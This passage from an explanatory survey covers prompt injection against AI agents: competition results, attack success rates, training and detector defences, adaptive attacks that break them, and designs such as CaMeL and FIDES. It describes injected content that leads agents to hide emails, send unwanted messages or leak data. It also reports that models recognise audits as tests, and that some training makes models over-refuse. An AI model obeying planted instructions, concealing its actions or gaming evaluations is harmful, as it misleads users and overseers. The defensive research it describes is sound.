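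Dividing 62,000 successes by 1.8 million attempts gives 3.4%, but the paper's average for direct and indirect attacks together is 12.7%, so the averages must use a different count of attempts. The organisers also made a benchmark, Agent Red Teaming (ART), from a subset of the attacks. With ten attempts at each goal, attackers succeeded nearly every time against most models, including two that hadn't taken part in the competition.

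The later competition tested only indirect injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and that 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Each participant saw a conversation in progress and controlled one piece of outside content, such as an email or a comment in a code file. In one scenario, a user asked an agent to check for urgent messages, and the attacker tried to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave that email out of the summary. An attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and then gave a final answer that didn't reveal it. A program checked the tool calls in most scenarios, and a language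 model graded the answer.

This concealment rule lowers the scores considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its answer passed the check in only about 53% of those cases, which gives the 8.5%. The 16% is more relevant for irreversible actions, such as sending money to a stranger, because it does little to help the user if the agent mentions the action afterwards.

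The success rate depends just as much on the denominator. The overall rate of 3.2% counts every attempt, including those that participants never submitted for judging. Of the 67,634 attempts they did submit, 12.8% succeeded. The organisers also counted the scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded. For Opus 4.5, that was 13 of 37 (35%), although only 0.5% of attempts against it succeeded.

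Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models and two more. The attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 53% of the time against Qwen3 VL 235B. The 44 attacks that had originally succeeded against Opus 4.5 had success rates of 44% to 81% on the other models, while none of those that had originally succeeded against Qwen worked on Opus. Attacks developed against a more vulnerable model are therefore a poor way to test a more robust one.

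### What the AI companies report

AI companies publish results like these in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. In 2025, attacks in the ART benchmark succeeded against most models within ten attempts, but by 2026 they almost never succeeded against Anthropic's models. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a success rate of 0.1% for a single attempt and still close to zero for 100 attempts.

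Anthropic then switched to a harder test. According to the Japanese news aggregator TechFeed, the company developed it with Gray Swan, the UK institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), because Anthropic's models had nearly saturated the old one. The new test has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. A single attempt against Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. For the earlier Opus 4.8, the rates were 0.5% and 5.5%.

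The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent, in Anthropic's own software, failed in all 129 test scenarios. This is an excellent result, but it doesn't show that attacks never succeed. If they worked in 2.3% of such scenarios, a test of 129 would still have about a 5% chance of recording no successful attacks.

Two models from September 2026 did at least as well. Anthropic calls Claude Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on the newer external benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test in the card. But it says Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances.

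A product may be safer than the model inside it, because companies add safeguards such as filters. VentureBeat reports figures from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In one type of agent, an attacker who made 200 attempts had a 78.6% chance of succeeding at least once without safeguards and a 57.1% chance with them.

OpenAI's results follow the pattern of the 2025 competition. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), the GPT-5.6 system card shows low failure rates for direct injection and higher rates when the attack arrives through tools or outside content.

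The figures for Google's models come from outside tests. In Dziemian and colleagues' rerun, 45% of the attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. On a different Gray Swan test, attack success rates for models including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 reached 92%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The two results for Gemini 3 Pro needn't conflict, because the tests used different attacks, but they show that a percentage means little without a description of the test.

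### One attempt or a hundred

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

An attacker who can send more emails for free can probably succeed even when each attempt has only a 1% chance. The chance that 100 independent attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

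Real attempts aren't independent. The published results for four Claude models make it possible to compare the formula with what happened:

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted by the formula | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, without safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
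| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The formula overestimates the attacker's success in every row, and its error is largest when there are many attempts. This is probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose a model is immune in half of the scenarios and fails 2% of the time in the rest. Its average failure rate is 1%, but after 100 attempts the attacker has succeeded in only 43% of scenarios, because more attempts don't help in the immune half.

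Attempts can also depend on each other in a way that helps the attacker. A person who sees why one attempt failed can improve the next, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed. In the 2026 competition, the number of successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. The participants hadn't run out of ideas by the end, even against the most robust models.

A 1% success rate could mean either that every hostile page works on one user in a hundred or that one page in a hundred works on nearly every user. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. A page that hijacks one user's assistant will therefore probably hijack many others that use the same model. An attacker who can test pages in private needs to publish only the most effective one.

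### Are more capable models more robust?

There is good evidence that newer and larger models from the same company resist injection better. In the 2026 competition, attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% against the larger Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.5, the largest of the three. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was more capable and more robust than Nova 1 Premier. Gemini 3 Pro also resisted injection better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8.

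The pattern largely disappears across models from different companies. Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. More capable models were slightly more robust (a correlation of −0.31), but with so few models this could easily be chance (*p* = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, yet attacks worked 8.5% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% on Kimi K2.

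A company's newer models don't always resist injection better than its older ones, either. In Gray Swan's tests, single attempts succeeded 4.7% of the time against Opus 4.5 and about 18% of the time against its successor, Opus 4.6, although the two tests may not have used identical attacks. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an external injection benchmark but scored between two older models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, on safety tests for coding and computer use.

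Reasoning before acting, which usually makes a model more capable, has had mixed effects on how often attacks succeed. It reduced the share of rerun attacks that worked on Kimi K2 from 35% to 30%, but made Qwen3-8B more vulnerable in the MCPTox tests. Reasoning may make a model better both at detecting out-of-place instructions and at carrying them out.

Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training affect its resistance to injection more than its general ability does, and the evidence supports this. Ability probably helps when a company also trains the model to resist injection. The model with the best science score isn't necessarily the safest one to connect to an inbox.

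### What the rates leave out

Models can get better at resisting a fixed set of attacks over time without becoming more secure in general. After the 2026 competition, the organisers gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, so that it could fix the weaknesses. This is sensible, but a company that trains on these attacks may improve more against similar attacks in benchmarks than against new ones. If the test material itself gets into the training data, researchers call it contamination.

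In guidance published by its parent agency, NIST, CAISI advises testers to keep adapting their attacks to the system under test. Salbego (2026), in *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, tested 14 models with an adaptive method that isolates individual variables, and Gray Swan plans to repeat its competition with new scenarios every quarter. Adaptive testing matters most for judging defences, because they can look perfect against old attacks but fail against new ones.

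CAISI also recommends examining the results for each task, not just the average. An assistant might never follow injected instructions to transfer money but often follow ones to recommend a product. Another might do the reverse and have the same average, yet the two would pose very different risks to a bank.

Most tests also use short tasks. The 2026 competition gave the agent a single turn after the planted text appeared, so an attacker couldn't build up to a request over several messages, as Check Point Research's Discord user did. In other ways the competition was easier for attackers than real life, because participants could read the whole conversation and knew which tool call they needed to trigger. A stranger writing a hotel review would have to guess. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often agents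 fail in ordinary use.

Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects figures from Anthropic's alignment audits, which put a model in invented situations and look for bad behaviour. The model's internal activity indicated that it treated the situation as a test, and that this affected a choice it made, in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 32% of those for Opus 5.

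Those audits weren't injection tests, and cheema points out that Anthropic gives little indication of which way the awareness changed the behaviour. A model that suspects a trap might refuse a planted instruction that it would follow in a real inbox, or it might comply because it concludes that nobody can get hurt. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a related caution that an absence of observed failures in the company's alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings.

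Finally, an attack success rate doesn't measure how often an agent encounters attacks. The Common Crawl study described earlier found about one planted instruction for every 78,000 web addresses. An agent that read 1,000 randomly chosen pages a day would encounter one roughly every 78 days. If it followed 0.2% of them, it would fail about once in 107 years, but a million such agents would together fail about 26 times a day. Most of those failures would be trivial, since many of the planted texts only promote a product. This calculation doesn't apply to targeted attacks, because an attacker can send instructions directly to the agent, for example by emailing the traveller's assistant every morning.

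## Training models and filtering inputs to resist injection

Developers can try to stop a model from obeying planted text by marking the text as data, training the model to ignore commands in it, or running a detector for attacks. All of these lower attack success rates in tests, but most do much worse against attackers who adapt to them.

### Marking untrusted text

The simplest measure is a line in the developer's prompt telling the model not to take instructions from a document. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024), Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft found that this hardly helped GPT-3.5-Turbo. They got better results with spotlighting, which means also marking or transforming the document before the model reads it. They tested this on 1,000 synthetic documents, each with a planted instruction to reply with a single keyword. Without spotlighting,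 GPT-3.5-Turbo followed the planted instruction in roughly 50–60% of cases when asked to summarise the document.

| Version | What the model receives | Attack success rate, GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Delimiting | The text with a marker at each end | About half the original rate |
| Datamarking | The text with a special character in place of every space | 3.1% for summaries, 8.0% for answering questions |
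| Encoding | The text in a code such as base64, which the model must decode | 0.0% for summaries, 1.8% for answering questions |

Hines and colleagues advise against relying on delimiting, because an attacker who learns which markers the developer uses can imitate them. Datamarking didn't lower GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores on four language benchmarks. Encoding lowered them sharply because the model made decoding mistakes, though this was mostly not a problem for GPT-4. The paper's summary gives an attack success rate below 2%, which matches the results for encoding but not for datamarking on GPT-3.5-Turbo.

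Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) examined a version of spotlighting that inserts a marker into emails every eight characters, and found that the markers help mainly by breaking up the tokens of the planted command. The model can still summarise the email but is less likely to recognise the command. In that case, spotlighting protects the model partly by garbling the attack, and the model may not have learned much about who wrote which parts of the text.

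### Training a model to rank its instructions

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to give text more or less authority depending on its source. The developer's instructions rank highest, followed by the user's and then tool results. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it fits the higher-ranked ones. The flight assistant should answer in Portuguese if the traveller asks, but it should ignore a reviewer who asks for her bookings.

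The training data included instructions the model should follow and instructions it should ignore. For the first kind, the researchers split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts with different ranks and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For the second kind, they trained the model to give the answer it would have given without those instructions. They treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as one to ignore, and they used another model, trained by trial and error, to write injections for web search results.

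The training improved robustness by up to 63% on the main tests and up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training data. The model kept its general abilities, but it refused harmless requests more often in two tests designed to provoke such refusals. Wallace and colleagues wrote that their models were probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks.

The ranking works only if the application labels each text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a model trained to defer to privileged text will also defer to an outsider's text that the application has mislabelled as privileged. An attacker can exploit this by poisoning a tool description, since applications commonly place tool descriptions beside the developer's own instructions.

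OpenAI later repeated the training with attacks generated as the model learned. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) reports that this raised GPT-5-Mini's average robustness across 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%, with little loss of ability. The paper warns that a model can learn to refuse too much as a shortcut.

### StruQ and SecAlign

*StruQ* (2024) combines training with a fixed input format. Ordinary software puts the developer's prompt and the outside data into separate parts of the input, and the model learns from examples to obey only the prompt. Some of these examples include a command in the data, paired with the correct answer to the original prompt. The paper reports good protection against attacks written by hand, but only some improvement against attacks optimised by a program.

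*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) attributes this weakness to StruQ's training only on the right answer. This makes the right answer more likely, but a model can produce so many different answers that it does little to make the attacker's answer less likely. SecAlign therefore trains the model to prefer the right answer to the attacker's. Suppose the prompt says to summarise a hotel review, and the review ends by asking for the capital of Peru. The preferred answer is the summary, and the rejected answer is "Lima". Software can make such examples by joining items from an existing dataset, so nobody has to write or rate them.

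Training then minimises this quantity, called the loss:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(*y*⁺|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁺|*x*) ) − log( π(*y*⁻|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁻|*x*) ) ] )

Here *x* is the input with the planted command, *y*⁺ is the preferred answer and *y*⁻ is the rejected one. π is the probability the model now assigns to an answer, and π₀ is the probability it assigned before this training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, which Chen and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how strongly the difference counts. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one than it was before training. Comparing against the earlier probabilities discourages unnecessary changes to the model.

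At the start, π and π₀ are equal, so the bracket is 0, σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training leaves the summary's probability unchanged but lowers the log probability of "Lima" by 30, the bracket is 30, σ(3) is 0.95 and the loss is 0.05.

Chen and colleagues tested both methods with optimised attacks that had full access to the model's internals. These were the highest attack success rates:

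| Model | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 89% | 27% | 1% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 97% | 45% | 8% |

SecAlign didn't reduce either model's general usefulness score, while StruQ lowered the Llama model's score by about 4.5 percentage points. However, the security test was narrow. It used 208 short tasks without tools, and an attack counted as successful if the reply began with one particular word.

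### Training against automated attackers

A model trained on a fixed set of attacks can overfit to them. In 2025 and 2026, AI companies described training in which an automated attacker keeps producing new attacks, or in which the model is rewarded for resisting attacks in simulated settings. Anthropic, for instance, exposes Claude to injections in simulated web pages and rewards it for recognising and refusing them.

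OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a model that attacks the company's browser agent with prompt injections. The model drafts an injection, receives a simulation of how the agent would respond, including reasoning that outsiders can't see, and revises the draft. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, but an injection caused the agent to send her CEO a resignation letter instead. OpenAI trained the agent against attacks found this way and released the new version to all Atlas users.

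In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker and several defending models at the same time. In each indirect injection exercise, the attacker can edit one tool result or a few unprivileged files. It earns a reward if the defender carries out the harmful goal. The defender earns a reward for resisting and finishing the user's task, so it gains little by refusing everything. When the researchers used only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow type of attack, so they trained it against many. The run used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model.

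The resulting attacker, GPT-Red, found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios in a replica of the indirect injection competition described earlier, compared with 13% for human attackers, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026). OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

After this training, GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded only 0.05% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, and its indirect attacks in the competition replica succeeded less than 4% of the time. OpenAI reports no loss of ability and no increase in unnecessary refusals. The results were weaker on material kept out of training, including GPT-Red's strongest attacks and some entire task types. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of attacks on every one of these tests and 89% on the best one. Grading errors explain some of the failures, but probably not all. Shilov and colleagues' separately trained attacker also succeeded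 36% of the time against GPT-5.6 Luna, so the training seems to protect only partly against unfamiliar attacks.

### Detectors

A detector scans a user's message or a tool's result and flags suspected attacks. The application can then block the text or warn the model. Detectors are easy to add because the main model stays the same. Many are small classifiers trained on both known attacks and harmless text.

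Input filters do badly when an attack looks like ordinary correspondence. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that the most effective real attacks now resemble the tricks fraudsters use on people. Detecting one is then as hard as detecting a lie, often without the context needed to check it. A detector sensitive enough to catch such attacks may also flag most harmless text, as one did with genuine tool descriptions in Hu and colleagues' tests. Three other defences in the same study still let more than 55% of attacks through on GitHub's server with GPT-4o.

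Some detectors monitor the model's actions. MELON runs the task twice. In the second run, it replaces the user's request with a request to summarise the tool results. If the model makes the same tool call both times, planted text probably caused the call. In principle, this catches attacks regardless of their wording, but the second run requires extra compute.

A detector could also read a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Ye and colleagues' role classifier, described earlier, did this and could predict which attacks would work. But harmless tool results, such as forwarded emails, can also contain text that reads like a user's request, and the detector might flag them too.

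The best published evidence for detectors comes from Anthropic's browser extension, where classifiers scan all untrusted content and the system adjusts Claude's behaviour after an alarm. In a test with an adaptive attacker who had 100 attempts per environment, these were the attack success rates:

| Model | No safeguards | Old safeguards | New safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
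| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The new safeguards made a large difference. Anthropic had improved both the classifiers and the response to an alarm, so the table doesn't show how much each contributed. Anthropic doesn't give a false-alarm rate with these results.

### Why a 1% false-alarm rate is a problem

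Suppose the flight assistant has a detector that catches 95% of planted instructions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless pages. At the rate in the Common Crawl study, about one planted instruction for every 78,000 web addresses, 7.8 million pages would give these results:

| | Pages | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| With a planted instruction | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless | 7,799,900 | 77,999 |
| Total | 7,800,000 | 78,094 |

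Only one alarm in 822 is real. An assistant that reads 1,000 pages a day would raise about ten false alarms a day and a real one every 82 days, and a person checking them would probably soon stop looking. If the application blocked flagged pages automatically, there would be about a 40% chance of it blocking at least one page during a task that involved reading 50 harmless pages.

Catching more attacks barely changes this, because even if the detector caught all 100, it would still raise 77,999 false alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could flag only about one harmless page in 82,000.

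The same detector is much more useful where attacks are common. If one in 100 messages to a company's public inbox were an attack, about half of the alarms would be real. False alarms also do less harm if the application keeps the page available and responds by making the model more cautious or asking the user before sending an email.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations tested 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated methods and, for many of the defences, human attackers. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Two of them, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly target jailbreaks.

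| Defence | How it works | Success rate of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by its source | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt, optimised against known attacks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to obey only the prompt | Succeeded in every case tested |
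| Meta SecAlign | Applies an improved form of SecAlign to a larger model | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Detect attacks with a classifier | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Detects attacks with a classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a secret test task | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Compares two runs of the task | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

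The fixed attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against Meta SecAlign. The rows don't rank the defences, because the researchers tested different defences with different benchmarks and attacks.

More than 500 people in a competition with $20,000 in prizes collectively beat all 40 challenges. On a selected set of scenarios, people collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. A failed automated attack is therefore weak evidence that a defence is secure.

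Zhan, Fang and colleagues had found much the same in an earlier study, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They bypassed all eight defences they tested, with attack success rates consistently above 50%.

A low attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks shows only that a defence stops those attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* advises researchers to try hard to break their own defences, both by hand and with automated attacks, and to make them easy for others to test. Even then, failed attacks don't prove that a defence is secure. The paper also warns against relying on a model to grade the results, because attacks can fool the grader too.

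The paper compares these failures with earlier work on image classifiers, where training on fixed attacks failed and only attacks optimised during training gave meaningful robustness. This is a good argument for methods like OpenAI's, though the classifiers became robust only to the kinds of attack used in training.

### Are the test attackers too strong?

Real attackers often have less information than researchers do. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their test attackers could see the model's internals, which most real attackers can't. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, the automated attacker received the detectors' confidence scores, and human competitors could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. Wallace and colleagues also say their GPT-Red test on the competition scenarios overstates real attackers' success because it leaves out the product's other safeguards.

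This objection has some merit, but it doesn't justify relying on the original near-zero results. MELON failed 76% of the time against an attacker who knew nothing about its design. Attackers can often buy the product they want to attack and test their text in private. Security researchers normally assume that the attacker knows how a defence works, because designs leak and a defence that depends on secrecy may fail everywhere at once.

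A better argument for these methods is that they make attacks more expensive. OpenAI says that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, and aims to keep raising the cost of an attack. In Anthropic's test, the new safeguards lowered the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need an average of 71 attempts to succeed once, up from about 13. That may deter someone who has to build a convincing website for each attempt, but not someone who can send thousands of emails for almost nothing.

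*The Attacker Moves Second* similarly calls detectors useful but limited, because they block some unsophisticated attacks. This is a reason for a company to use them, but not to give an assistant more access to private data.

### Defences tested adaptively since then

More researchers now test their own defences with adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the strongest fixed attack on each of several defences with the strongest adaptive one. The adaptive attacks raised the average success rate from 21.7% to 41.8% on Qwen3-4B, a small model, and by 11.5 percentage points on Llama-3.1-8B. The paper attributes the failures partly to defences that evaluate each piece of text separately, without checking whether the agent's actions still serve the user's task.

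*CounterSteer* (2026) changes a model's internal activations to make it less likely to follow planted commands. On both of the main models tested, an adaptive attacker that repeatedly rewrote its text succeeded about a quarter as often as without the defence. CounterSteer was good at stopping attacks that made the agent call the wrong tool, but worse at stopping those that changed an input to the right tool, such as an email's recipient. In one test, mildly worded attacks of this second kind succeeded in 13 of 18 cases, although almost none counted as successes under a stricter measure.

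A defence can also get a low attack success rate by making the model useless. *MINE* (2026) presents a defence that tries to remove only the planted passage from a document, and compares it with other defences under an attack designed to get past MINE. Two of the others, including MELON, kept the attack success rate low, but only by discarding the document that the model needed. On one set of questions, the model answered 9.8% correctly with MELON and 6.2% with the other defence.

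*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence set-ups against an attacker that tried to extract secrets from a model and improved its methods over hundreds of rounds. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held used ordinary application code to check the model's replies before they reached the user, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Such a check is easiest when the developer knows exactly which secret to look for. Code can't as easily recognise a recommendation that an airline has paid for, or an email that the traveller didn't want to send.

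## System designs that limit what an injected instruction can do

A developer can assume that planted text will sometimes fool the model, and build the application so that a fooled model can do little harm. Ordinary software enforces the limits on the model, so they hold however the attacker words the text. These limits usually make the assistant less flexible.

### The dual-LLM pattern

An early design of this kind came from Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, who split the assistant into two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never sees text from outsiders. The quarantined model reads outsiders' text but has no tools. A controller, which is an ordinary program, passes material between them. If the user asks for a summary of her latest email, it works like this:

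1. The privileged model asks for the email. The controller fetches it and stores it under a name, such as VAR1.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the reply as VAR2.
3. The privileged model asks the controller to show VAR2 to the user.

The privileged model handles only the names. If the email contains a command to delete the inbox, the command reaches a model that can't delete anything. Willison allows one exception, in which the quarantined model picks from a fixed list of categories and the controller checks that its answer is on the list before passing it to the privileged model.

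Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single bug that lets outside text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. An attacker could also use the summary to persuade the user to copy private data into a hostile website.

### CaMeL, step by step

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a further gap in the dual-LLM pattern and proposed a system called CaMeL to close it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes their main example, in which a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting and says that the meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's email address.

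1. The privileged model reads only this request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program finds the notes, extracts the document's name and Bob's address, fetches the document and sends it.
2. A custom interpreter runs the program. When it reaches the two extraction steps, it gives the notes to the quarantined model, which must reply in a set format, such as an email address.
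3. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. The address came from the notes, so it inherits the notes' tags.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. For email, the policy might require a trusted recipient and otherwise ask the user.

Suppose somebody has tampered with the notes so that the quarantined model returns the attacker's address instead of Bob's. A system using the dual-LLM pattern would send the document to the attacker, because the plan is correct and only the address is wrong. CaMeL's interpreter detects that the address came from an untrusted file and prompts the user for confirmation before sending. It would also do this for Bob's real address if that came from the same notes and he wasn't a known contact, because the tags record where an address came from, not whether it is correct.

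CaMeL has two separate protections, neither of which depends on recognising an attack. The fixed program prevents outside text from adding a tool call, and the tags and policies restrict the data that goes into the calls already in the program.

### How well CaMeL works, and what it costs

According to the summary in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark in its original tests, with comparable task performance. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version of CaMeL on 629 AgentDojo attacks, and none succeeded. But this version completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks (30%), while SecureClaw, the paper's own defence, completed 59 (61%). The adaptation may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage.

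CaMeL also uses more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured its token use with GPT-4o on AgentDojo and found that the median task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as with no defence.

Some of the lost usefulness arises because the privileged model has to write code to handle a tool's reply before the reply exists, so it needs the exact format in advance. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, added these formats to the tool descriptions and tested CaMeL with five models on 112 professional tasks, each divided among several agents. CaMeL still lowered the task success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The average loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, which suggests that the loss is smaller with better planners.

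Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date, which CaMeL's developers acknowledge is a burden. Willison doubts that ordinary users can manage it, because he finds such rules hard to think through himself. He hopes for good default policies.

### What CaMeL doesn't stop

An attacker can still corrupt the content of an action the user requested. If the traveller asks for a summary of hotel reviews, the quarantined model has to read the reviews, and a planted instruction can make it praise the worst hotel. The interpreter then lets the program send the false summary to the intended recipient, because every call is permitted.

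Outside text can also influence which branch of the program runs, which researchers call branch steering. If the program books the early flight when the reviews are good and the late one otherwise, a reviewer can affect the choice but can't add a third flight. Branch steering matters more for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because their plans need many branches to handle what might appear. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to such agents. A planner writes all the loops and branches in advance, a quarantined model describes the screen, and a separate verifier stops the run if it detects an attack.

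*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists three gaps in CaMeL: manipulated output, trust in the user's request, and side channels. The request may include text that the user pasted from a hostile page. Side channels are indirect signs of private information. For instance, someone who can see which tools an assistant calls may be able to infer the private fact that determined the choice.

### When several agents work together

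CaMeL's protection can fail when one protected agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, all running CaMeL. A coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, then asked a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. When the researchers planted an instruction in the database, the notification agent sent the Slack message and also emailed the summary to an outside address.

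The first two agents kept to their plans. But the coordinator put the database text into its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request and based its plan on it. The researchers had switched off CaMeL's data policies to test the fixed plans alone. A rule about trusted recipients might not have helped anyway, because the outside address now appeared to come from the user.

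They fixed this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data. An agent can still pass database text to another agent, but only as a stored value that the other agent's planner can't read. On their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate across five models was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with ordinary CaMeL and zero with the separate channels. Each figure covers 949 attacks per model. On the professional tasks, the separate channels lowered task success by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

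### Checking the whole plan first

CaMeL checks a policy only when it reaches the relevant tool call, so a long task can fail near the end. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check before any tool runs. It maps every path the program could take and checks those paths against rules about the order of events. A company security team's rule, for example, might require approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network.

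If a path breaks the rule, the software returns that path to the privileged model, which can repair the plan by adding the approval step. This avoids wasted model and tool calls. The software has to simplify loops, so it may reject some safe plans. CaMeL's own checks still run afterwards, because some facts, such as who may read a document, may not be known until the program fetches the document.

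### FIDES: labels that follow the data

Microsoft's FIDES also tracks data, but it lets the model choose its next step after each tool result, as an ordinary agent does. It gives every piece of data one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*).

When a text draws on several sources, its label combines theirs. The text is untrusted if any source is untrusted, and only people allowed to read every source may read it. For example, if the traveller, her sister and the airline may read her booking, but only she and her doctor may read her appointment, a message that draws on both may go only to the traveller.

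FIDES enforces two main rules. A consequential action must come from a trusted context, and a message may go only to people allowed to read its contents. To keep the context trusted, FIDES replaces untrusted text with named variables, much as the dual-LLM pattern does, but leaves trusted fields visible. If the model reads a variable's contents, its context becomes untrusted and FIDES blocks most consequential actions.

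An agent can often avoid reading untrusted content directly by asking an isolated model a narrow question about it, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, which is too little to contain a planted command, so a policy may allow the agent to act on it. An attacker may still be able to make the answer wrong.

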